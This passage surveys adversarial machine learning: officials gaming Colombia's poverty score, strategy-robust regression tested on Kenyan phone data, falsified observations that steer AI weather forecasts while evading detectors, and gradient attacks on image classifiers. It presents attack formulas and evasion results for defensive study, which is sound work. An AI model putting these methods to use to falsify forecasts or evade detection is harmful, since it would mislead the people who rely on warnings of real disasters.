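The officials had the scoring program before they had the formula. In principle, they could have entered invented families and worked out the weights from the resulting scores, just as an attacker can recover a linear model by querying it. There was no jump before 1998, which suggests that few of them did this on any scale. Secrecy may therefore have delayed widespread gaming by a few years, though it would not have stopped a determined official.

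The second version of SISBEN, introduced in 2003, had a new questionnaire and a new formula that the government kept secret. The government also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents individuals still manipulating the system under the second version. Even without the formula, a family can guess that hiding its refrigerator will lower its poverty score.

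The fourth version predicts a household's earning capacity and checks the household's answers against other databases. Unlike secrecy, cross-checks make false answers harder to get away with even when everyone knows how each answer affects the score. But they can only cover facts that another agency records. A tax or payroll database may expose a hidden salary, but it won't show whether a house has a dirt floor.

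Whether governments should keep their formulas secret remains in dispute. The jump at 47 is a strong argument for secrecy, but a family that is refused help can't check a secret formula, and neither can anyone acting on its behalf. The choice would be easier if a government could publish its formula without losing much accuracy.

### Putting a price on manipulation

Goodhart's law, based on an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, is that people distort a measure once it becomes a target. The law doesn't quantify the distortion. Strategic classification, which treats scoring as a game between a designer and the people being scored, makes it possible to calculate the distortion by assigning a cost to each change. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding even a nearly optimal scoring rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable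 time, but they found an efficient method for some kinds of cost.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) develop what they call strategy-robust regression, using one of these easier cases, in which the score is linear and the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. Suppose a score pays β cents for every phone call a person makes in a week, and making d extra calls takes ½cd² cents' worth of effort. After d extra calls, the marginal cost is cd cents per call. The person stops when this equals the reward, β, which happens after β/c extra calls.

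With many behaviours, the weights form a list β and the costs form a matrix C. The diagonal of C holds the cost of changing each behaviour alone, while the other entries record whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. Someone whose natural behaviour is x chooses the behaviour v that maximises

α + βᵀv − ½(v − x)ᵀC(v − x),

which is the score minus the effort. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives β = C(v − x), so the person's best response is

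x* = x + C⁻¹β.

The constant α drops out because people receive it whatever they do. In the example with one behaviour, the score rises by β × β/c = β²/c, and effort uses up half of that gain. Halving the weight β halves the number of extra calls and cuts score inflation to a quarter.

Ordinary regression chooses α and β to fit the behaviour in the training data. Strategy-robust regression fits the behaviour that the rule itself will cause, by minimising the average over all people i of

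(yᵢ − α − βᵀ(xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β))².

Here yᵢ is the true value and Cᵢ is the person's cost matrix. This resembles adversarial training of a linear model, except that everyone wants a higher score and how much each person changes their inputs depends on Cᵢ.

### Why unequal costs do the damage

If everyone can manipulate a linear score equally easily, the designer can undo the effect by changing the constant term. Take two invented borrowers, Asha and Ben, and a score that awards two points per weekly call. Asha naturally makes 10 calls and deserves 20 points. Ben makes 20 and deserves 40. If c is 1 for both, each makes two extra calls, and their scores rise to 24 and 44. The lender subtracts four points from everyone, which returns the scores to 20 and 40. Asha and Ben don't change their behaviour, because the constant doesn't affect what an extra call is worth.

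Now suppose calls are easy for Asha (c = 0.5) and hard for Ben (c = 2). She makes four extra calls and he makes one, so they score 28 and 42. Subtracting five points from each score leaves Asha's three points too high and Ben's three points too low. Subtracting any other constant would still leave the scores 14 points apart, when the true difference is 20.

| | Deserved score | Score with equal costs | Score with unequal costs |
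|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Ben | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 | 14 |

Similarly, if every family in Colombia could take exactly five points off its score, a cut-off of 42 would admit the same families that a cut-off of 47 would have admitted without cheating. But a family's chance of getting a lower score probably depended on its local officials, so lowering the cut-off would have penalised families in honest municipalities.

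Across a large population, if ease of gaming is unrelated to the true value, differences in how easily people can game add noise to the score. This noise grows with the square of the weight on a behaviour, so strategy-robust regression puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake. In the online appendix to the same paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a case where ease of gaming is related to the true value. Gaming then makes even an ordinary model more accurate, because the ability to game is itself informative, and the robust method increases the weights on those behaviours. In another simulation, where everyone has the same ability to game, predictions stay equally accurate as gaming becomes easier, but people waste more and more effort on it.

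### Why lasso doesn't solve the problem

The lasso also shrinks weights, but its penalty ignores how easily people can change each behaviour. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the first of two behaviours is the better predictor, with a true weight of 1.4 against 1 for the second, but it is also eight times easier to manipulate. As the penalty grows, the lasso drops the second behaviour before the first, even though people will fake the first. Ridge regression also continues to give more weight to the first. The strategy-robust method shifts weight to the second as manipulation gets easier.

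When all features are equally hard to manipulate, the robust method penalises weights in much the same way as ridge regression. This is consistent with the close match between ridge regression and training against ℓ2 attacks, which also treat all features equally.

Another simple defence is to leave out the features that look easiest to fake. This makes a rule harder to game but also discards useful information, and in simulations it did worse than keeping those features and adjusting their weights.

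### A test with 1,557 phones

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method in Nairobi, in what they believe is the first field trial of its kind. They modelled the trial on digital credit, in which lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around that time. The lenders already had trouble with gaming. According to a 2015 press report cited in the paper, a fraudster studied one lender's decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

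The researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, battery levels and apps used. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they instead paid participants according to what a formula inferred about them.

In some weeks, people received a flat payment and used their phones as usual, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app randomly assigned each person a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call, up to a limit. A few people faced deductions instead. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute the average change in behaviour to the rewards and use it to calculate the manipulation costs.

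| Behaviour | Estimated cost, in cents per action squared | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column follows from the response formula, in which a one-cent reward produces 1/c extra actions. Texts were far easier to fake than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to fake than incoming. Simple counts were easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day. The estimates for single behaviours are imprecise, however. In a direct comparison, paying one cent per text led to an estimated 24.5 extra texts a week, with a standard error of 16.

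People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, which matters for the theory. Those in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy as those in the bottom tenth. People who reported advanced technical skills found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Other weeks used targets such as intelligence, measured by a reasoning test, or marital status. The experiment randomised whether the payment came from a lasso rule or a strategy-robust rule, each with at most three features, and whether participants saw the rule. Those who saw it received the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would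 earn.

The lasso rule for income paid 0.625 cents per call made and 0.065 cents per text received, and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The response formula predicts that an average participant who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule reduced the deduction to 0.107 cents, and the predicted drop to only three texts. It kept most of the reward for calls and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to fake.

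### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured error as the typical dollar gap between what a person received under a rule and what that person's true characteristics merited. The table combines the results for all the targets.

| | No incentive to game | Hidden rule | Disclosed rule | Model's forecast for the disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso rule | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
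| Strategy-robust rule | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the lasso rule increased its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing a robust rule instead led to an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden lasso rule (standard error 4.2 points). Björkegren and colleagues used the hidden lasso rule as the baseline for both figures because they wanted to know what a lender would lose by giving up secrecy. The disclosed robust rule's error was about 11% higher than the hidden robust rule's. The errors in the 2026 appendix are the same.

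When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the lasso rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). When nobody was gaming the rules, the robust rule was about 2% less accurate.

The experiment supports the idea that disclosed rules do badly because some people can game them more easily than others. Björkegren and colleagues tested how well different models of behaviour predicted which rules would do so. A model that left out unobserved differences in gaming ability did no better than assuming that nobody would game. A model that included them ranked the rules much better, though it greatly overestimated how badly the lasso rules would fail.

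There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. The researchers preferred targets for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that these are probably more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen targets. Phone use was also a weak predictor. In the reported regressions it explained less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so the typical error was only about 1% smaller than if the rule had predicted the average for everyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the methods perform under gaming than about whether phone data can identify good borrowers.

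### Secrecy and retraining, or disclosure

Many companies keep a scoring rule secret and retrain it when people learn to game it. Secrecy alone worked well in the Kenyan experiment, where participants who couldn't see the rule moved in the rewarded direction only 38.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those who could. Secrecy probably protects a score built on obscure correlations better than it protects a poverty questionnaire, because few people would guess that texting less makes them look richer, while it is obvious which answers make a family look poor.

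The test conditions also favoured secrecy. Participants had a week at a time and could gain at most about $10, and by design, nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced a hidden rule for the same target. Real applicants can share what they learn, and a fraudster with 30 SIM cards can run experiments. When such people work out a secret rule, the lender may get no warning before the losses begin.

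Retraining can repair some of the damage, but it may also cycle between the same rules. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary regression puts a high weight on an easily faked behaviour, and people fake it. The retrained model drops that behaviour and relies on others, so people stop faking the first and fake those. The first behaviour then looks reliable again, and the next model uses it again. The rule is still switching after a thousand rounds. Its average squared error is about 0.3 to 1.6 on the data used to fit it, but over 1,000 once people respond. The robust rule has an error of about 7 both before and after they respond.

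Björkegren and colleagues chose those numbers to show how bad the problem can get. With costs estimated from the Kenyan data, repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was slight for predictions of income, but predictions of intelligence ended up less accurate than if the model had never been retrained.

Retraining also requires the true outcomes, which may not be available for years. A lender therefore has good reason to plan in advance for how people will respond, as the robust method does. Disclosure also has value of its own. Björkegren and colleagues point out that the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

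A designer can combine secrecy and robustness. The hidden robust rule had the lowest error of the four in the experiment, although its lead over the hidden lasso rule was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.089). A lender could train a robust rule, keep it private for as long as the law allows, and lose much less if it leaked. A government that has to explain its decisions may find a 9.3% increase in error acceptable. It is unknown whether the increase would be similar for a national poverty score, because benefits worth far more than $10 would justify far more effort to cheat. The method would also need a realistic account of who cheats. In Colombia, estimates of how hard the score was to manipulate, if based on how families behave, would have missed the officials who altered records in bulk.

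The main practical obstacle is measuring the costs, but rough estimates may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations of a disclosed income rule, the guesses produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference, but even the measured costs brought little improvement.

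## AI weather forecasts and falsified observations

Families in Colombia and phone users in Nairobi changed their own features to get a better score. Weather forecasts aren't used to score people, but many organisations supply the input data, which come from satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations. Someone who falsified a small part of those data might be able to choose the forecast.

### A regression on the whole atmosphere

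Weather services have traditionally used numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer uses approximate equations of physics to project an estimate of the current atmosphere forward in time. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, instead learned to forecast from weather records covering 1979 to 2018 (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023). It predicts the atmosphere 12 hours ahead from the present state and the state 12 hours earlier.

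A state is a grid of 720 by 1,440 points around the globe. At each point GenCast uses six surface quantities, such as air temperature and sea-level pressure, and six others, such as wind and humidity, at 13 levels of the atmosphere. That makes 84 numbers per point and about 87 million per state. The model therefore has about 174 million features and 87 million outputs, compared with three features and one output in the lender's formula.

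GenCast is fitted on the same principle as other learned regression models, since its training minimises a weighted squared error. It also learns its patterns from data, so they need not reflect physical laws.

Unlike ordinary regression, GenCast produces one possible future instead of an average of them. It starts with random noise and removes it in 20 steps, guided by the two known states, which takes 39 runs of its neural network. Models that work this way are called diffusion models. GenCast then feeds the result back in as input, and after 30 rounds it has a 15-day forecast. Repeating the process with fresh noise gives an ensemble of forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast's ensemble beat the leading physics-based one, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 comparisons.

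### From scattered measurements to a grid

Few instruments sit exactly at a grid point, and many points have no instrument nearby. Weather services fill the gaps by data assimilation. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, this process takes a short-range forecast based on earlier observations and adjusts it towards the latest ones in a way that is consistent with physical laws. Isaksen (2013) reports that twice a day, ECMWF used 11 to 13 million observations to correct 80 million variables.

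ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the combination of forecast and observations as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical errors of each source. Suppose the short-range forecast for a site is 15°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer there reads 17°C with a typical error of 2°C. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives the forecast 80% of the weight and the thermometer 20%, so the estimate is 15.4°C. Someone who tampers with the thermometer so that it reads 1°C higher raises the estimate by only 0.2°C.

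GenCast takes its starting states from this process, so it still needs traditional models, as Price and Willson (2024) point out in Google DeepMind's announcement of its release.

### Adversarial observations

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast by making small changes to its two input states. Their attacker knows the whole model and controls one polar-orbiting satellite, which passes over each grid point about twice a day. The attacker picks a region and a goal, such as maximising the lowest predicted wind speed around London.

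The worst direction of change in GenCast depends on the current weather, whereas in linear regression it is the same for every input. The attack therefore takes 50 small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. After each step it adjusts the changes so that, for each variable, they average zero across the grid and their standard deviation stays below a cap. This works like a separate ℓ2 budget for each variable, limiting the total size of the changes but not how many values the attacker alters or where.

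Imgrund and colleagues set the cap according to the influence of one satellite. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so they reasoned that an average one accounts for more than 1% of total observation error. To be conservative, they allowed the attack to increase the noise by only 0.25%, measured against the "background error". This is the typical gap between the short-range forecast and the final estimate.

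The paper's abstract puts the attack at less than 0.1% of the measurements. That figure is easy to misread, because the experiments limited the added noise and let the attack alter values all over the grid. The 0.25% is probably the increase in total noise. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack with the original budget, given as 0.07 in normalised units. Adding independent noise 7% as large as the existing noise raises the total by √(1 + 0.07²) − 1, or about 0.25%. On this reading, if the background error in temperature were one degree, a typical change would be 0.07 degrees.

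GenCast's many random steps make the gradient hard to compute. A two-day forecast takes four rounds of 39 network runs, which is too many to trace backwards, and a change that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next. During the search, Imgrund and colleagues therefore replaced the 39 runs in each round with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, and drew new noise at every step so that the final perturbation would work across many draws. In a smaller test of 200 cases, a cruder approximation cut the attack's effect to 59% of its full size for wind, 72% for temperature and 34% for rain.

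### Invented storms and hidden ones

Imgrund and colleagues tested their attack on a coarser version of GenCast with about 65,000 grid points. They randomly chose 100 large population centres and a time in 2022 for each, then altered the data from two days earlier to try to make the model forecast extreme wind, heat or rain. A change counted as extreme if it exceeded a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maximum departures from normal weather. They compared their method with AdvDM, an attack on image generators, and DP-Attacker, an attack on robot controllers.

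| | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average added noise needed for an extreme forecast | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Average change with 0.25% added noise | 30.7 m/s | 24.6°C | 221 mm |
| Detection rate, new attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| Detection rate, DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Detection rate, AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

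The change in wind speed is comparable to the winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Neither earlier attack could create extreme wind or rain within the same noise limit, and only one of them, DP-Attacker, could create extreme heat. Attacks on places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but still less than the limit.

The attack could also hide real disasters. In three case studies, Imgrund and colleagues altered the data two and a half days before the peak of a historical event. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed the storm raining out over the sea before reaching land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they aimed for weaker wind at the true landfall near New Orleans and stronger wind at another point on the coast. The predicted storm moved to the new location, and so did its centre of low pressure, which the attack hadn't targeted.

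The third case was less convincing. The attack removed the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast but overshot, producing summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

### Hiding inside measurement noise

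Weather services already check observations against nearby ones and against the best available estimate. Those checks are meant to catch natural errors, and the attack's changes stay within the range of such errors.

Imgrund and colleagues then tested a detector that was given the exact amount of natural noise in the data and checked whether the total variance was too high. Even with this information, it caught at most 3.07% of the attacks (see table). A real version of this test would do worse, because the amount of noise varies and nobody knows it precisely.

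The 0.20% detection rate depends partly on how many false alarms the defender will accept. A variance test flags altered data at least as often as clean data, so the false-alarm rate here is at most 0.20%. A more sensitive setting would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

The test also does not measure the pattern of the changes. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, where they have limited influence on heavy local rain. The attack also made GenCast's internal calculations depart well from their usual course. A better detector could check for these signs, although an adaptive attacker could try to avoid them.

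To make their attack hard to detect, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, concentrated its changes in fine detail and left broad weather patterns mostly alone. Of the three standard anomaly detectors they tested, one found only 7% of the altered inputs. Another found 95%, but about a third of its alarms were false. In daily use, nearly all of its alarms would be false, because real attacks would be much rarer than the altered inputs in this test. Detectors for altered images have a similarly poor record.

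### An attack on FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an earlier learned model from Nvidia that predicts 20 variables without GenCast's random steps. They altered its starting state so that its next-day forecast would resemble the weather five days ahead. With no limit on the changes, the forecast came closer to this false target than to the actual next-day weather. Changing only the air temperature near the ground gave similar results.

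Confining the changes to South America worked less well. The forecast there shifted but did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from neighbouring areas, which dilutes a local change.

One study found that FourCastNet tolerates random noise but not deliberate changes that are smaller in total. The changes totalled 57% of the noise when temperature was altered everywhere, and 11% when it was altered only over South America. But the noise covered all 20 variables, while the attack altered only temperature. Per altered value, the attack was about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the global case and about twice as large in the South American case. On the scale such models normally use, both attacks would typically change temperatures by more than ten degrees, which a routine check should notice. The study is good evidence that the model is sensitive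 to deliberate changes, but weak evidence that an attacker could hide them.

### From the grid back to the satellite

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of GenCast, since Google has published its code and weights. Imgrund and colleagues accept that keeping a model secret would make the attack much harder. An attacker who could test only one altered input per 12-hour cycle would need about 500 days for 1,000 tries. The attacker could train a substitute model on published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

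The assumption that the attacker can alter the assimilated grid is more doubtful. A satellite operator controls instrument readings, which mostly measure radiation, not wind or temperature. Assimilation weighs those readings against the short-range forecast and millions of other observations, then adjusts the result to fit physical laws. One satellite may be unable to produce the precise pattern across many variables that the attack needs, even if that pattern is small enough overall. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own experiments, which insert fields directly into AI models and so skip the weighing of uncertainties in real assimilation.

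Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise limit is conservative and already reflects what one satellite could do. This addresses the size of the changes but not their pattern. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replace old ones. The researchers suggest this could even help the attacker, who could spread smaller changes over several days because assimilation carries past observations forward. They did not test this or run any attack through an assimilation system.

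Their strongest reply is that future systems forecasting directly from observations would let an attacker calculate the best change to each reading. Such systems already exist in research. Slides from an ECMWF lecture describe Aardvark Weather, which replaces assimilation with a learned model, and ECMWF's own AI-DOP, which uses no physics-based input. On one standard measure, Aardvark's forecasts were about a day behind ECMWF's physics-based ones.

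Attackers could plausibly gain access to the data. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 cyberattack on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that temporarily disrupted its satellite imagery. But interrupting a data feed is much easier than secretly adding a calculated pattern to it.

### Would other models notice?

A service that runs several models might notice that only one predicts a hurricane. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) gives some reason for hope, since six learned models reacted very differently to strong random noise. Aurora and SFNO tended to remove the noise and return to realistic weather, while GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS were severely disrupted. However, random noise is only weak evidence of how the models would react to an attack.

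Ueyama and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They fed GraphCast, another Google model, perturbations computed to suppress extreme rain in GenCast's forecasts. In the three cases they show, GraphCast's predicted rainfall also dropped sharply in India and Brazil, but not enough in Japan. Using different models therefore helps, but not reliably. An attacker who knew all the models could also search for one perturbation that fools them all.

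Physics-based forecasts offer a more independent check. Imgrund and colleagues consider using one whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather, but raise two objections. The check would miss attacks that hide a real disaster, because a forecast of calm weather would never trigger it. And a disagreement between the forecasts wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

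The first objection doesn't apply to a service that always runs both models. If the physics-based model still showed Katrina heading for New Orleans, forecasters would at least know that the disagreement needed explaining. Imgrund and colleagues still regard parallel systems as inadequate in the long term. Their second objection is a good reason for that view, because the more often the AI model is right, the less weight forecasters will give to the physics-based one.

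### Is it just the butterfly effect?

The physics-based model might also be fooled if it started from the same falsified data, because weather is chaotic and small errors in the starting state can grow into large errors in the forecast. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble includes starting perturbations chosen because they grow quickly, much as an attacker would choose them. Ueyama and colleagues cite proposals, going back to a 2002 paper by Ross Hoffman, to steer real storms with small, well-placed changes.

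The attack on GenCast probably exploits flaws in what the model learned, as well as any real sensitivity of the atmosphere to small changes. The evidence is the odd changes at high altitude, together with tests by Ueyama and colleagues. They reran the attack on all 219 events in 2022 that met their definition of extreme rain, changing only temperature and wind and forecasting 12 hours ahead. It removed 95% of the predicted rain in the target areas. In some cases the rain almost vanished without increasing nearby, which they consider physically unrealistic. Their own method, which guides GenCast towards drier but plausible weather, removed up to 85% and moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas.

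None of these studies tested the altered states in a physics-based model. Ueyama and colleagues warn that such a test is difficult, because these models need physically balanced starting conditions and unbalanced changes may quickly die out. If they do, physics-based forecasts would resist this particular attack. A fair comparison would also have to search, within the same budget, for the changes to the starting conditions that most harm the physics-based forecast.

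### Services at risk and their defences

Learned models have moved from research into daily forecasting. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites an ECMWF newsletter article announcing that the centre's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, had become operational. Google publishes live GenCast forecasts under the name WeatherNext Gen, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses as a baseline for a newer model. Imgrund and colleagues reported in 2025 that NOAA was also preparing to use AI models.

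Defences have developed more slowly than attacks. Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require too much computation for models of this size, or to make them less accurate than traditional forecasts, but they didn't try it. They recommend that developers test new models against attacks like theirs, and that military and space operations use only trusted data, even if this makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. Arif and colleagues point to methods for proving robustness, but don't apply them to a weather model. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) presents another attack that alters AI forecasts to falsify the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones.

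Imgrund and colleagues also argue that services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data. The evidence does not support going that far while physics-based forecasts still run alongside the AI models and no one has shown that the attack works through data assimilation. The case for delay would be much stronger for a service that planned to drop both physics-based forecasts and assimilation.

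## Image classifiers: a decade of broken defences

The attack on GenCast follows the model's gradient and keeps its changes within a set limit. Researchers developed that method on image classifiers, which take pixel brightnesses as features and return a score for every possible label. Researchers have since published hundreds of papers on defending these models. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

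### The discovery

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked a classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. Their method repeatedly computed the gradient of the classifier's score and changed the image slightly in the direction that made "3" less likely. The changes could total at most 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. If an image exceeded that limit, the method moved it back to the limit. The classifier then mistook a 3 for a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

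That classifier was linear. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks, which pass an image through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in the valid range.

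Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the desired label a low probability.

The search succeeded on every image tested. It made AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, label a range of pictures as ostriches. Across 64 examples, the typical change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 grey levels. On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero.

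### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J is the loss for the true label y, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. In a linear model, this is exactly the strongest ℓ∞ attack. In a network, it is an approximation that treats the loss as linear near x.

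An ε of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier. That is roughly the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. With an ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

Repeating the step gives a stronger attack, projected gradient descent:

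xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and Π returns the image to the permitted region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel. If the budget is 8 grey levels, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so Π changes 109 to 108.

Projected gradient descent can stop at a local maximum of the model's loss, so testers run it from several random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried 100,000 starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but reached very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The method became the standard first test of a defence, but it works only when the gradients show which changes to the image will raise the loss.

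Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. In linear regression, that argument depends on how the features and the attack budget scale. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's main assumption on real networks. If a network were linear around an image, the original and altered images would lie in the same linear region. They did not, and the network bent significantly more along the attack's direction than along a random one. The success of a one-step attack therefore doesn't show that networks are nearly linear.

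### Why one attack fools many models

Szegedy and colleagues also tested images made to fool one model on other models that they had trained separately. The table shows some of the results for MNIST. Both networks classified all the unaltered digits in this test correctly.

| Source of the altered digits | Typical change per pixel | Errors by a network with 100 units per layer | Errors by a network with 200 units per layer |
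|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a heavily regularised linear model | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% |
| Attack on the 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% |
| Attack on the 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |

The attacks on the two networks transferred only weakly. Those on the linear model transferred much better, partly because they changed the images more, but random noise twice as large still caused only about a tenth as many errors.

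Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar features, which probably explains most of the transfer of attacks between them. The substitute model doesn't have to be a close copy of the original. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes for detectors of malicious PDF files on only 100 files, a fifth of the number used for the originals. Attacks developed on the substitutes succeeded almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of the originals.

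Later attacks average the gradient over transformed copies of the image, so the result depends less on the particular model used. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that images made this way on a single network succeeded an average of 69.0% of the time across nine defended settings. Transfer is also useful for testing defences, because one that stops direct attacks but fails against images crafted on another model is probably masking its gradient.

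### Features that predict well but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes both the vulnerability of classifiers and the transfer of attacks between them to the training data. Each input x has a label y of +1 or −1. The paper calls a feature f useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

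Suppose a texture feature averages 0.3 on cats, labelled +1, and −0.3 on dogs, labelled −1, so it helps a classifier tell them apart. An attacker who can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction can move its average to −0.2 on cats and 0.2 on dogs, so that it predicts the wrong label. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so the classifier learns to use this feature as readily as a robust one that predicts equally well.

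Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, they started with an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same internal features in that network as the photograph did. The new image's other features had no connection with the label. An ordinary network trained on the new images did well on the original test photographs and resisted some attacks on them. When they built the images with an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

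In the other, more surprising experiment, the researchers picked a random label for each photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then added the altered picture, labelled "cat", to a new training set. To a person, nearly the whole set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified about 63% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

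In a harder version, all images from a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible shapes would give the wrong answer on the real test. Accuracy was still about 44%, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes. This also explains why attacks transfer, since separately trained models can learn the same fragile features from the same kind of data.

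One objection is that some adversarial images contain no such information. Preetum Nakkiran constructed images that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist and claim only that fragile features are one cause of the weakness. Gabriel Goh objected that, by their definition, a feature can count as fragile just because it mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. They reply that networks trained on such mixtures could not have done well in the experiment with the wrong labels.

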